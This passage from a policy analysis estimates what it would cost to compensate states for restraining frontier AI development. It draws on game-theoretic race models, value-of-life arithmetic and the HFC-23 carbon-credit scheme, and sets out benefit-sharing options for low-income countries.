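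Defence budgets are a cruder guide to what large powers will pay for security. In 2024, the United States spent about $1 trillion on its armed forces, and outside estimates put China's spending at about $300 billion. At a discount rate of 5 percent, ten years of spending at those rates has a present value of about $7.7 trillion for the United States and $2.3 trillion for China. The $11.8 trillion gap in the example above is equivalent to about $1.5 trillion a year for ten years. If most of that gap were strategic value, the United States would have to value winning one race more than everything its armed forces do. That seems high, though not impossible if the race decided who could dominate whom.

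A military budget is an imperfect measure of strategic value, however. A country might be willing to pay far more than it does now to avoid being conquered, and much of what it spends has nothing to do with AI. If better AI were worth a tenth of the American military budget, its strategic value would be $100 billion a year, or about $770 billion over ten years. That is far less than the trillions in income that a lasting ban might cost.

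### How much winning is worth

The case for a very high price assumes that the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI could dominate the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt this in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that a state might need to be many steps ahead of its rivals to overcome their nuclear deterrents. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which take time to build even with excellent AI.

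A lead that large may be hard to get. Followers can train their own models on the outputs of the leader's, which is cheaper than advancing the frontier. Well-resourced governments could steal the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the highest level would stop the most determined state attackers. A state that feared domination could also sabotage its rival's data centres or even bomb them.

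Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the argument by scoring each outcome. Supporters of racing might score mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 4, racing together at 2 and being left behind at 0. Racing then scores higher whatever the other state does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for racing together to 1 because of the added danger, and the score for racing alone to 3 because victory may not bring dominance. A state then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. The scores are based on their judgement rather than measurement, but they show that the value of winning has to fall only a little before restraint becomes a sensible choice.

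In Tan's formula, their argument implies that the follower gets a larger share of the prize. If the follower can expect 40 percent instead of 10 percent, the payment from an outside fund falls from $11.8 trillion to $2.2 trillion. Whether leads last could therefore change the payment more than fivefold.

The evidence so far favours the sceptics. Chinese and open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so copying still works. This could change if AI took over most AI research and the leader kept the results to itself, which is roughly what a positive *λ* means in Sytsma's model. Better security at the leading laboratories would protect dangerous models from theft, but it would also make being first more valuable and so raise the compensation needed to give it up.

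Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that very rapid self-improvement would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no state would dominate. Sytsma leaves this possibility out of the model by assuming that the AI works reliably. The reply is a good reason to lower the expected value of winning, but it will not persuade a government confident in its own engineers.

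They also argued in 2025 that no real race was under way, partly because governments were investing little in frontier AI. That argument is harder to defend now that the US Treasury secretary insists that American laboratories must keep their lead. Still, one government's decision to race makes others more likely to do the same, so governments can be partly responsible for the high price of restraint.

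### Limits that bind both rivals

Tan's gap is what a state loses by coming second in a race that somebody wins. If an agreement stops both rivals from deploying, neither comes second, and most of that loss doesn't occur. Each state gives up its chance of dominating the other but also avoids the risk of being dominated, and for evenly matched rivals the two roughly offset.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a study of chips that can prove how their owners use them, work out when such an agreement would hold without payment. They set the value of mutual restraint to each state at 1 and the value of winning at *W*. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If *p* is the chance that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe and *q* is the chance that a state which cheats first goes on to win, provided there is no catastrophe, cheating doesn't pay as long as

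*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1

With the assumed values of 1.5 for *W* and 10 percent for *p*, a state would cheat only if it thought its chance of winning was above 74 percent. The threshold would still be 67 percent with no risk of catastrophe, so most of the stability comes from the limit being mutual. Inspectors who catch cheating early help keep *q* close to 50 percent, because the other side can respond before it falls far behind.

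When the left-hand side is more than 1, the excess is the payment that would keep the state in the agreement. The table shows this payment as a percentage of what mutual restraint is worth to the state, assuming a 10 percent risk of catastrophe.

| Value of winning (*W*) | 50 percent chance of winning | 80 percent chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None | 8 |
| 2 | None | 44 |
| 5 | 125 | 260 |

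Whether money is needed depends largely on the value of winning, which is disputed. Aarne and Petrie set this value, *W*, at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that cared only about keeping what it has would put *W* near 1, while one that valued every extra bit of territory and resources equally would put it between 2 and 10. They concede that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe, so the model may understate the temptation to cheat.

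A state that is well ahead is the hardest to satisfy, because it gives up a better-than-even chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the trailing state could offer it concessions. If strategic position were the only issue, China might therefore have to pay the United States.

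## How fear of catastrophe lowers the price

In Tan's race model, the damage from a catastrophe cancels out, so it doesn't change the compensation needed to accept second place. It does lower the price of a limit that binds both sides, because the limit makes the damage less likely. A government that fears catastrophe enough would agree to such a limit without compensation.

### What people pay to avoid a risk of death

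Economists value small risks of death by looking at what people give up to avoid them. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies value each expected death prevented at about $10 million or more when they write safety rules.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies this method to AI. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's output per person. Jones also points to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Americans cut back activity to avoid it, and the country lost nearly 4 percent of a year's output. This suggests people might also give up output to reduce the risk from AI, but Covid was already killing people when Americans cut back,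 and the losses were brief.

Jones then asks how much a country should spend each year on making AI safer. In the central case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would eliminate half of the avoidable part. This case counts only people alive today. The table shows how the answer changes when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

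| Assumption changed | Best spending (percent of output a year) | Risk that remains (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk of 2 percent | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| $5 million per life | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| An equal number of future people also count | 29.5 | 0.56 |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. He concludes that the United States should probably spend at least 1 percent of its output, which Gilson (2026) estimates is more than $310 billion a year.

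These spending figures look too high by Jones's own valuation. In the central case, a person with an income of $85,000 would pay about $13,400 a year for ten years, or $134,000 in total. That would cut the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to include the safety gained from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If it included all ten years of costs, the best spending would be zero in the central case and 15.8 percent for a risk of 10 percent.

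This problem does not affect the value of a given cut in risk, which is the quantity used in the price formula. Restraint could also reduce the risk at far lower or far higher cost than the safety spending in Jones's model.

### A planner who would give up most of the world's consumption

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, arrive at much larger sums. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity or permanently takes away people's control over their future.) They imagine a benevolent planner who decides for all of humanity after AI has taken over the economy. Consumption grows 5 to 40 percent a year, but there is a 10 percent chance that the AI kills everyone immediately. The planner can make the AI completely safe by giving up a fixed share of consumption every year, forever.

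The planner would give up roughly 70 percent or more. With growth of 30 percent a year and a discount rate of 3 percent, the share is 87.5 percent. Even with a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent chance 50 years later, the planner would give up more than 10 percent.

These results assume that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. The share that the planner would give up is then

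share = 1 − e^(−*p* × [ln *C* + *g*/*r*])

Here *p* is the risk of extinction, *g* is the growth rate and *r* is the discount rate. *C* is today's consumption divided by the subsistence level, at which being alive is worth no more than being dead. The published results imply that *C* is about 47,000, which puts subsistence at roughly a dollar a year. If subsistence cost $1,000 a year instead, the 87.5 percent would fall to 75 percent.

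About half of what the planner is protecting in the 87.5 percent case is future growth, most of which comes from the AI. The figure therefore measures what the planner would pay to have AI safely, and is a poor guide to what anyone would pay to do without it. The maximum risk the planner would accept to get the AI at all is more relevant to a ban. The next table shows this maximum for the same growth and discount rates. The left-hand column measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the last column shows the results with subsistence set at $1,000.

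| How quickly extra consumption loses value | Highest acceptable risk (percent) | With subsistence at $1,000 a year (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (each doubling adds the same) | 45 | 68 |
| 1.5 | 0.28 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 1.2 |

A planner in the top row would give up 87.5 percent of consumption to eliminate a 10 percent risk, but would still take that risk if the only alternative were to have no such AI. This planner would therefore have to be paid to accept a ban. Planners in the other two rows would refuse a 10 percent risk and accept a ban without payment.

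Growiec and Prettner prefer a value of 1.5, because most studies of individuals find values above 1. They caution that people's attitudes to their own consumption may be a poor guide to how much risk humanity should take. They also expect that a few political leaders or company heads will make the decision, and suspect that such people are unusually willing to take risks.

### How large a cut in risk pays for restraint

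At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Cutting the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point is therefore worth $34 trillion to the United States. That is slightly more than $32 trillion, RAND's low estimate of the income lost by never building autonomous AI. If the estimate is updated with actual 2025 output, the loss is $37 trillion, and the risk would have to fall by 1.1 points to offset it. Much smaller cuts in risk would offset the losses from shorter delays.

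| Restraint | Income lost by the US ($ trillion) | Break-even cut in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, counting losses through 2045 | 37–86 | 1.1–2.5 |
| Ban, including later years | 74–237 | 2.2–7.0 |
| One-year delay | 11 | 0.3 |
| Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait | 3–5 | 0.1 |

The break-even cut in risk is larger if the catastrophe is further off. If it would come in ten years, the average person would have fewer years left to lose, and Jones's figure for a life at that point is $7.5 million. At his discount rate of 1 percent, the risk would have to fall by 1.6 percentage points to justify a $37 trillion loss. At RAND's discount rate of 8 percent, it would have to fall by 3.1 points. The second figure is probably too high, because people will value their lives more as they get richer, but it is inconsistent to discount lost income heavily and lost lives hardly at all.

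The method also becomes less reliable as the risk grows. Most people who would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk couldn't pay $1 million to avoid a 10 percent risk, which is ten thousand times larger. By this arithmetic, cutting the risk by 10 percentage points would be worth $340 trillion, or 11 years of American output, and no government could collect that. A large cut could still make restraint worthwhile, but governments wouldn't value it at the full calculated amount.

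A country's size and wealth matter less than they might seem to. If a poorer country values a life in proportion to its income and a ban costs it the same share of output, its break-even cut is also 1.1 points.

### Three governments with different beliefs

Beliefs about the danger and about what restraint would achieve can change the price by more than $100 trillion. The table compares three hypothetical governments that each have America's population and would lose $37 trillion from a ban. It leaves out strategic value and benefits in kind.

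| What the government believes | Cut in risk (points) | Value of the cut ($ trillion) | Payment needed ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is 10 percent and a ban would halve it | 5 | 170 | −133 |
| Risk is 0.1 percent and a ban would eliminate it | 0.1 | 3.4 | 34 |
| Risk is 10 percent but a ban would barely lower it | 0.2 | 6.8 | 30 |

A government that thinks a ban would halve a 10 percent risk of catastrophe would sign without being paid, and would still sign if the ban removed only an eighth of the risk. It might also pay others to join.

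The government that puts the risk at 0.1 percent needs almost full compensation for a ban. It might accept a 60-day wait that cost $3 trillion, but only if it thought the wait would remove nearly all the danger, which is implausible for such a short delay.

The government that doubts a ban would work fears catastrophe as much as the first, but would need almost as much compensation as the second, because it may expect other countries to build the dangerous systems anyway. Better inspections could persuade it that a ban would work, but more warnings about AI would not.

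Actual estimates of the risk cover this whole range. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Growiec and Prettner list an estimate of 0.38 percent from people with strong forecasting records. Eliminating a 0.38 percent risk would be worth about $13 trillion to the United States, so a government that believed the forecasters would still need $24 trillion in compensation to accept a ban.

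A pause can also disappoint a government that expects it to allow more time for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, emphasises that nobody knows how productive this research is. In one illustrative scenario, developers would need to make their most advanced model 57 times safer to keep the monthly chance of disaster below a fixed ceiling and finish no more than a year late. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule could meet both goals.

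If safety research produced nothing, slowing down could increase the danger, because people would spend longer using risky models before the transition ended. A lasting ban avoids this problem because it prevents the most dangerous models from being built. A government could therefore reasonably expect a large safety benefit from a ban and almost none from a short pause.

### Lives lost to delay

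Restraint may also lead to deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, namely ordinary mortality. Everyone alive today will die unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, so the loss of future generations does not count against taking the risk.

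In the simplest version of the argument, building superintelligence increases average life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 97 percent. For a person with 40 years left, that threshold implies that success would bring more than 1,300 years of life. Bostrom doesn't treat 97 percent as an acceptable risk, because this version leaves out too much. But a high risk is often still worth accepting in versions that allow for progress in safety and for the diminishing value of extra years. In many of them, the best plan is to advance quickly until superintelligence is within reach and then pause briefly.

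Counting these deaths can change the price considerably. About 3 million Americans die each year, or 0.9 percent of the population. If AI would prevent them all, a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.9 percentage points to save as many Americans as would die because of it. That is three times the reduction needed to make up for the lost income. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the figure falls to 0.09 points.

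Governments don't weigh lives this way, however. A policy that killed most citizens so that the survivors could live for a thousand years might raise average life expectancy, but no elected government could defend it. Many people also want their children to grow up and the world to continue, however long they live themselves. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agrees that people have such preferences and that concern for children favours waiting longer, but he adds that people may also want their parents to live well, which favours going faster.

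The same objection applies to the $10 million figure. Agencies use it for hazards such as car crashes and air pollution, where they can count the deaths. A finance ministry may give much less weight to a catastrophe that has never happened. If it valued the reduction in AI risk at a tenth of what the standard figure implies, the cut in risk needed for a ban to break even would rise from 1.1 to 11 points, and only governments that thought the danger very high would sign without payment.

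### Why frightened rivals still race

Competitors can agree that they are in great danger and still refuse to slow down, because each decides for itself and counts only part of the harm it might cause. Gan models three laboratories moving from AI that can automate the engineering work of AI research to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it takes 69 months, and the extra time cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent.

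The laboratories face the same technology and the same dangers in both cases. What differs is how much safety they require before they will accept another month's delay. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to probability when the risk is small. Under the common rule, another month is worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of 8.3 points:

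| Reason for refusing delay | Hazard reduction required (points per month) |
|---|---|
| Payoffs arrive later | 0.25 |
| Two-thirds of the danger falls on the other laboratories | 0.50 |
| A rival becomes more likely to win the market | 7.50 |
| **Total** | **8.25** |

Competition for the market seems to explain nearly everything, but the two causes reinforce each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives every advantage of speed, including the chance of winning, three times as much weight relative to the danger. The share each cause explains therefore depends on which one Gan removes first.

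| Share of the extra risk from racing that competition explains (percent) | Full-speed risk of 75 percent | Full-speed risk of 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| If Gan removes competition first | 91 | 69 |
| If Gan removes it second | 39 | 20 |
| Average | 65 | 44 |

The shared danger explains the rest, which averages 35 percent in the more dangerous case and 56 percent in the less dangerous one. If the laboratories were only competing for the market, a promise to share the profits might be enough to slow them down. When they also share the danger, each laboratory still needs a reason to care about the harm it could do to the others.

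The model's numbers are weak evidence about real laboratories. Gan set the strength of competition to make racing laboratories devote half of their computing power to research, so the model isn't independent evidence that competition is that strong. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, no strength of competition yields a research share of half. The model's laboratories also choose one research share for the whole period, while real ones would react to each other's progress.

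A government should be more cautious than a laboratory in the model, because a catastrophe would take its population and not just a business. But the United States has only about 4 percent of the world's people, so if its government ignored foreign deaths, it would leave out about 96 percent of the deaths from an extinction caused by American AI.

An example shows how this creates a positive price. Suppose three countries each have America's population, and restraint would cost each of them $20 trillion. Each country's restraint lowers the risk to all three by 0.3 percentage points, which is worth $10 trillion to each. A country that acts alone loses $10 trillion, so it would demand at least that much. If all three act together, each gets $30 trillion of safety for $20 trillion and needs no payment. A binding agreement could therefore save the payer $30 trillion compared with buying restraint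 from each country separately.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the analysis to two countries. In its illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond. Each country gains 1.5 when a pause replaces a race, with 0.9 coming from lower risk and 0.6 from lower development costs. Neither needs to be paid to join, but each could gain another 0.7 by cheating.

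A payment of 0.7 for keeping the agreement would remove that temptation, but the payer would still need inspectors to know whether the country had complied. Inspections can also deter violations without a payment if a country that detects cheating responds by resuming its own development. In the example, a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter cheating.

Too much fear can weaken this deterrent. When Gan assumes an 80 percent risk from racing, the leading country would rather keep waiting than resume a race that would probably kill everyone. Its threat to resume racing if a rival cheats is not credible until about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Regular payments that stop when inspectors find cheating would give it a safer way to punish the rival. Money could therefore help keep an agreement in force even between governments frightened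 enough to sign it without being paid.

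## Which states would need paying, and in what form

The cost of restraint depends largely on which states need paying. The United States and China would give up the lead in AI. A few dozen other countries might be able to build frontier systems if they pooled their resources. The remaining countries, more than a hundred, have no prospect of building such systems soon, so they would lose very little by promising not to. The table gives a rough idea of each term in the price formula under an agreement that limits everyone.

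| | United States and China | States that could build together | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income lost by signing | Very large | Moderate to large | Close to zero |
| Strategic value lost by signing | Large, especially for the United States | Moderate to large | Close to zero |
| Safety gained by signing | Large | Moderate | Very small |
| Most useful benefit in kind | A say in the rival's decisions | Guaranteed access and shared control | Cheap access |

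### Donors who need compensation themselves

The ozone fund moved money from rich countries to poor ones. With AI, the states that would give up the most are also the most likely donors, so they would partly be paying themselves. By RAND's lowest estimate, a lasting ban would cost the United States $37 trillion and China $23 trillion. If all other countries repaid that $60 trillion in equal instalments over twenty years, at RAND's discount rate of 8 percent, they would owe about $6.1 trillion a year, or 9 percent of their annual output.

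The main thing the United States and China can offer each other is their own restraint, so a payment would only have to cover the difference between what each gives up. Finke notes that the incentives to sign an agreement may depend heavily on how far ahead the leader is. It is hard to imagine Congress accepting cash from Beijing for giving up the American lead, so concessions on trade or security seem more likely.

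Finke also expects that governments willing to negotiate a limit would mostly believe that AI is dangerous, because many leading AI figures in both countries have signed a statement about the risk. Those signatures are weak evidence of what a finance ministry believes. But a government willing to negotiate at all probably fears AI more than most do, and so would need less money.

A state that halts a serious AI programme may want power rather than goods. If China stopped in exchange for access to American models, the United States could withdraw that access once China had fallen too far behind to respond. A vote on when anyone may train a larger model would be worth more to China, but the United States would find it harder to concede.

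### Mid-sized economies

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose that "bridge powers" build frontier AI together. These are mid-sized economies that each have considerable talent and computing power, but not enough to keep up with the frontier alone. Training a model costs the same however many countries use it, so it makes sense for them to share the cost. They also have researchers to draw on, since 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

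Their projections suggest that a group of countries could afford it. The cost of the most expensive training run would rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the most expensive computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion.

The plan still looks optimistic. In October 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, compared with 15 percent for China and 5 percent for the European Union. The other six members of the G7 together had less than a tenth of the US total. The cost projections may also be too low. The projection for 2026 is $1.1 billion, but Amodei had expected training runs of $5 to $10 billion by then. Money may not be enough. Abecassis and colleagues observe that Meta struggled to reach the frontier despite having plenty of chips, partly because it had too few leading researchers.

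The bridge powers would ask for more if the United States and China had already agreed to stop. While those two race, a joint project by the bridge powers has little chance of catching up, so they would give up little by promising not to build. Once the leaders halt, the bridge powers could reach the frontier in a few years and then pass it. As an invented example, suppose that reaching the frontier first would be worth $2 trillion to them. A 5 percent chance of doing so is worth $100 billion, and a 50 percent chance is worth $1 trillion. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore multiply the price of other countries' restraint by ten.

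The United States could lower that price by making refusal harder, because a joint project would need American-designed chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends using chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". CNAS (2025), a Washington research organisation, suggests a gentler approach of offering other countries useful AI applications so that they feel less need for their own frontier computing power. Both proposals aim to protect America's lead, but the same tools could support an agreement that limited America too.

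Access alone might not satisfy the bridge powers, because they want to build their own AI to avoid depending on someone else's. Abecassis and colleagues write that a country risks losing its data or its service if it buys foreign AI, and falls behind if it doesn't. An acceptable payment would probably have to include some control over the AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes one way to share control, in which the United States and its allies buy a computing cluster together and train a frontier model on it. Members could use the model remotely or run copies at home. Such a project would fit an agreement that allowed one shared programme and banned the rest, but China would be unlikely to agree to halt while an American-led alliance continued.

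### Countries with little to give up

Malawi loses almost nothing by promising not to train a frontier model. A worldwide ban would still cost it some income, whether or not it signed. Malawi may have a strong moral claim to compensation, but it can't enforce that claim by refusing to join.

Signatures from countries with no AI industry still matter, because a laboratory that can't train a model at home could move to a country outside the agreement. If one of these countries had cheap electricity, its government might welcome the investment. Signing would then mean giving up that investment, and the government could ask for a share of what its signature was worth to others.

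Other treaties contain similar exchanges. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the one in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that accept inspections.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts this idea to AI. The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing the benefits of nuclear technology while reducing its dangers. The United States and its democratic allies would lead a coalition whose members regulate their own AI, keep high-risk models away from outsiders and share the benefits with one another. The shared benefits would be a side payment, since they would compensate members for the burden of regulation.

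The plan could attract many countries that have little to give up, because they would gain access to technology they could not build. It would do much less to restrain the countries leading in AI. O'Keefe wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead, so a country worried about American AI would get safety rules but not a halt. The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because inspectors can distinguish a power station's fuel from bomb material, while the same AI model might help one user design a vaccine and another design a pathogen.

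### Access, chips and shares of revenue

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) identifies three reasons to share the benefits of AI internationally: to speed up growth in poorer countries, to help those countries develop and regulate technology on their own terms, and to advance the sharing government's own interests, for example by winning allies or persuading others to accept safety rules.

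Aid can buy restraint only if the recipient has to promise restraint to get it. A donor who only wanted to reduce poverty would help a country that refused as much as one that agreed. Wanting countries to be technologically independent can even conflict with restraint, because it is a reason to help more of them build advanced AI.

The same study describes three things that donors could share. The last column applies its concerns to a restraint agreement.

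| What donors share | Examples | Attraction | Problem for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for development | Chips, cloud computing, data, training for engineers | Countries can build AI for local needs | The same resources can help build forbidden systems |
| Access to AI | Free or cheap use, copies of models | Each extra user costs little | Misuse, or dependence on the supplier |
| Money | Cash, shares in AI companies, a development fund | Recipients can spend it on anything | Donors must provide the full value |

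Dennis and colleagues point out that cash can be more valuable to recipients than goods that cost the same, because a government can spend it on AI, roads or hospitals. Cash also doesn't spread dangerous technology. But companies and their shareholders may resist giving up profits.

Restraint would also reduce the value of a share of AI companies' revenue. In the investor's model of a two-year pause, a 1 percent share of AI revenue in 2029 would bring in about $12 billion instead of $24 billion. Recipients of a revenue share would earn more if the agreement collapsed, so a fixed payment would give them a better reason to support the agreement.

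### When access is a bargain

Access to AI can be worth more to the recipient than it costs the giver, because AI is expensive to develop but cheap to provide to one more user. At the start of 2025, a standard ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. A year's subscription cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries, so few people there would have bought one.

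Suppose serving each user costs the company $3 a month and the normal price is $20. In a poor country, the service would raise a typical user's income by $10 a month. Nobody there would pay $20, so the company loses no sales by offering free access. Serving 10 million people would cost $360 million a year and raise their combined income by $1.2 billion. A donor would have to give them $1.2 billion in cash to help them as much.

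The advantage disappears if people would have bought the service anyway. In a rich country, free access costs the company $20 a month in lost sales and saves the user $20, so it is equivalent to a cash payment. Free access may add little if good open-weight models are already available. If those models supply $8 of the $10 gain, access to a better one adds only $2 and costs $3 to provide. Dennis and colleagues also warn that customers elsewhere could disguise their location to get the low price.

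A more serious problem is that access can spread the abilities the agreement is meant to limit. Chips that run existing models can also train new ones. Dennis and colleagues cite research suggesting that sharing technology could even start a race, because a state that was too far behind to compete might decide it now had a chance. Access to existing models carries less of this risk under a treaty that already permits their use, though some models could still help people launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

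Suppliers can make access safer by running the model on their own computers, where they can watch for misuse and cut off a user. But recipients fear that suppliers will use this control to cut them off. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their main AI services in China, Russia or Iran, among other countries. A government that had built its hospitals' software around an American model would worry about losing access too.

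This fear makes access worth less. Over ten years, the $1.2 billion a year in the example has a present value of $9.3 billion at a 5 percent discount rate. If the recipient expects a 10 percent chance each year of losing access for good, the value falls to $5.7 billion. A country that loses access could also end up worse off than if it had never had access, because its companies might have neglected the alternatives.

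Giving the country its own copy of the model would remove most of its fear of losing access, but nobody could take the copy back. One compromise is to provide the newest permitted model remotely and a local copy of an older one, so that a cut-off is a setback rather than a disaster. Donors could also place money with a neutral bank, which would pay it to the recipient if the donors withdrew access without good reason.

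### Paying for restraint can encourage threats

If donors pay countries not to build frontier AI, a country that never planned to build it can make money by threatening to. A climate scheme shows how payments like this can go wrong.

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23 as waste. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, factories in developing countries could earn credits by destroying this gas and sell them to polluters in richer countries. Each tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In *Issues arising from the implementation of potential project activities* (2005), the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC) worked out what this meant for a factory, in dollars per tonne of HCFC-22 produced.

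| | Credits sell for $5 | Credits sell for $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 335 credits | 1,675 | 3,350 |
| Cost of destroying the HFC-23 | 175 | 175 |
| **Gain from destroying the waste** | **1,500** | **3,175** |
| Price of the refrigerant itself | 1,000–2,000 | 1,000–2,000 |

Destroying the waste could therefore earn a factory more than selling the refrigerant. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. Their output of HCFC-22 also seemed to depend mainly on the scheme's rules.

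The damage to the climate is less certain. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, studied 12 plants in China and Mexico. The rules limited each plant's credits according to its past output. Managers learned about the scheme in 2003, but the period that set their limits ran through 2004, so they had time to raise their limits by producing more. In the study's middle scenario, about 14 percent of the credits rewarded reductions that never happened. Strict rules also denied the plants credit for a nearly equal amount of real reductions, so the two errors roughly cancelled out. Under other assumptions, the net effect ranges from a substantial increase in emissions to an even larger decrease.

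Russian plants operated under a related scheme with weaker oversight, and the results were worse. After one plant began claiming credits, the rate at which it produced sulphur hexafluoride, another potent waste gas, rose from 2 to 16.9 percent, according to Yeo (2015), in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*.

Even where the scheme did no harm to the climate, buyers paid far too much. In *Struggle over “super” greenhouse gas*, Meng quotes a campaigner who valued China's 256 million HFC-23 credits at more than €1.6 billion, even at a record low price. Destroying the gas had cost about €43.5 million, so the credits were worth 37 times as much. The Chinese government took 65 percent of the income, which gave it a reason to defend the scheme.

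When the European Union decided to stop accepting the credits from 2013, Xie Fei, an official at the Chinese fund that managed the money, said of the Chinese producers, "If there's no trading of credits, they'll stop incinerating the gases." The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, called this a "climate ransom". Xie told Meng that he was only reporting the companies' views and had not made a threat. Buyers who had paid for years still faced the prospect that the factories would release the gas as soon as the payments stopped.

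A fund for AI restraint could create the same incentive on a larger scale. Suppose it paid $2 billion a year for ten years to any country that owned a leading computing cluster and agreed not to train frontier models on it. Abecassis and colleagues project that such a cluster would cost about $5.7 billion in 2026. The payments would have a present value of $15.4 billion, and the owner could still rent out the chips to run existing models. If ten countries bought clusters to qualify, the fund would owe $154 billion to countries that had never intended to build frontier AI. The world would also have ten more clusters that could train it if the agreement failed.

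It would help if the fund counted only the chips and laboratories that a country had before the payments were announced. Munnings and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the HFC-23 scheme, which excluded new factories. But those factories then earned nothing for destroying their waste, and an AI fund with a similar rule might fail to restrain a country that became able to reach the frontier after the cut-off date.

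The HFC-23 scheme could also have paid factories the cost of destroying the gas plus a small profit, instead of the market price of a credit. An AI fund can't easily do this for countries that could reach the frontier, because nobody knows how much restraint would cost them. It could offer every other country the same amount per person, so that none would gain by making threats.

### A bill for the countries that only want access

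The estimate below covers low- and middle-income countries except China and India, which amounts to about 130 countries and 4 billion people. A few of them, such as Brazil, might ask for more on the grounds that they could join a frontier project. The estimate leaves out such demands. It also assumes that countries sign in exchange for three things:

- free access to a good existing AI model for everyone who wants it and is online
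- grants for internet connections, electricity and devices
- a national office to enforce the agreement and work with inspectors

Without the grants, many people could not use the AI. In 2023, only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online. All the inputs are guesses, and costs are in billions of dollars a year unless the table gives another unit.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
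| People using the free AI | 500 million | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| Cost of serving each user per month | $1 | $3 | $5 |
| **Cost of access** | **6** | **36** | **120** |
| Grants at $2, $5 or $10 per person | 8 | 20 | 40 |
| National offices at $5, $20 or $50 million each | 0.7 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| **Total per year** | **15** | **59** | **167** |

The middle estimate has a present value of about $450 billion over ten years. That is about 1 percent of the $37 trillion that a lasting ban would cost the United States, but far more than governments have offered so far. The US government's Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, for example, pledged $100 million.

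These figures are the cost of an attractive offer, but many of these countries might sign for much less, since they give up so little. They could instead demand full compensation for the better AI that a worldwide ban would deny them. Their combined GDP is roughly $17 trillion a year, so by RAND's lowest estimate, their loss would be about $20 trillion. They would have little power to collect it, because refusing to sign would not get them the better AI.

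The bill also depends on how much the fund pays the AI companies for each user. The table assumes that the fund covers only the cost of serving them. If it paid the standard subscription price of $20 a month instead, the middle estimate would rise from $59 billion to $263 billion a year, and most of the money would go to the companies whose restraint the agreement was meant to secure.

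## How large a compensation fund could be

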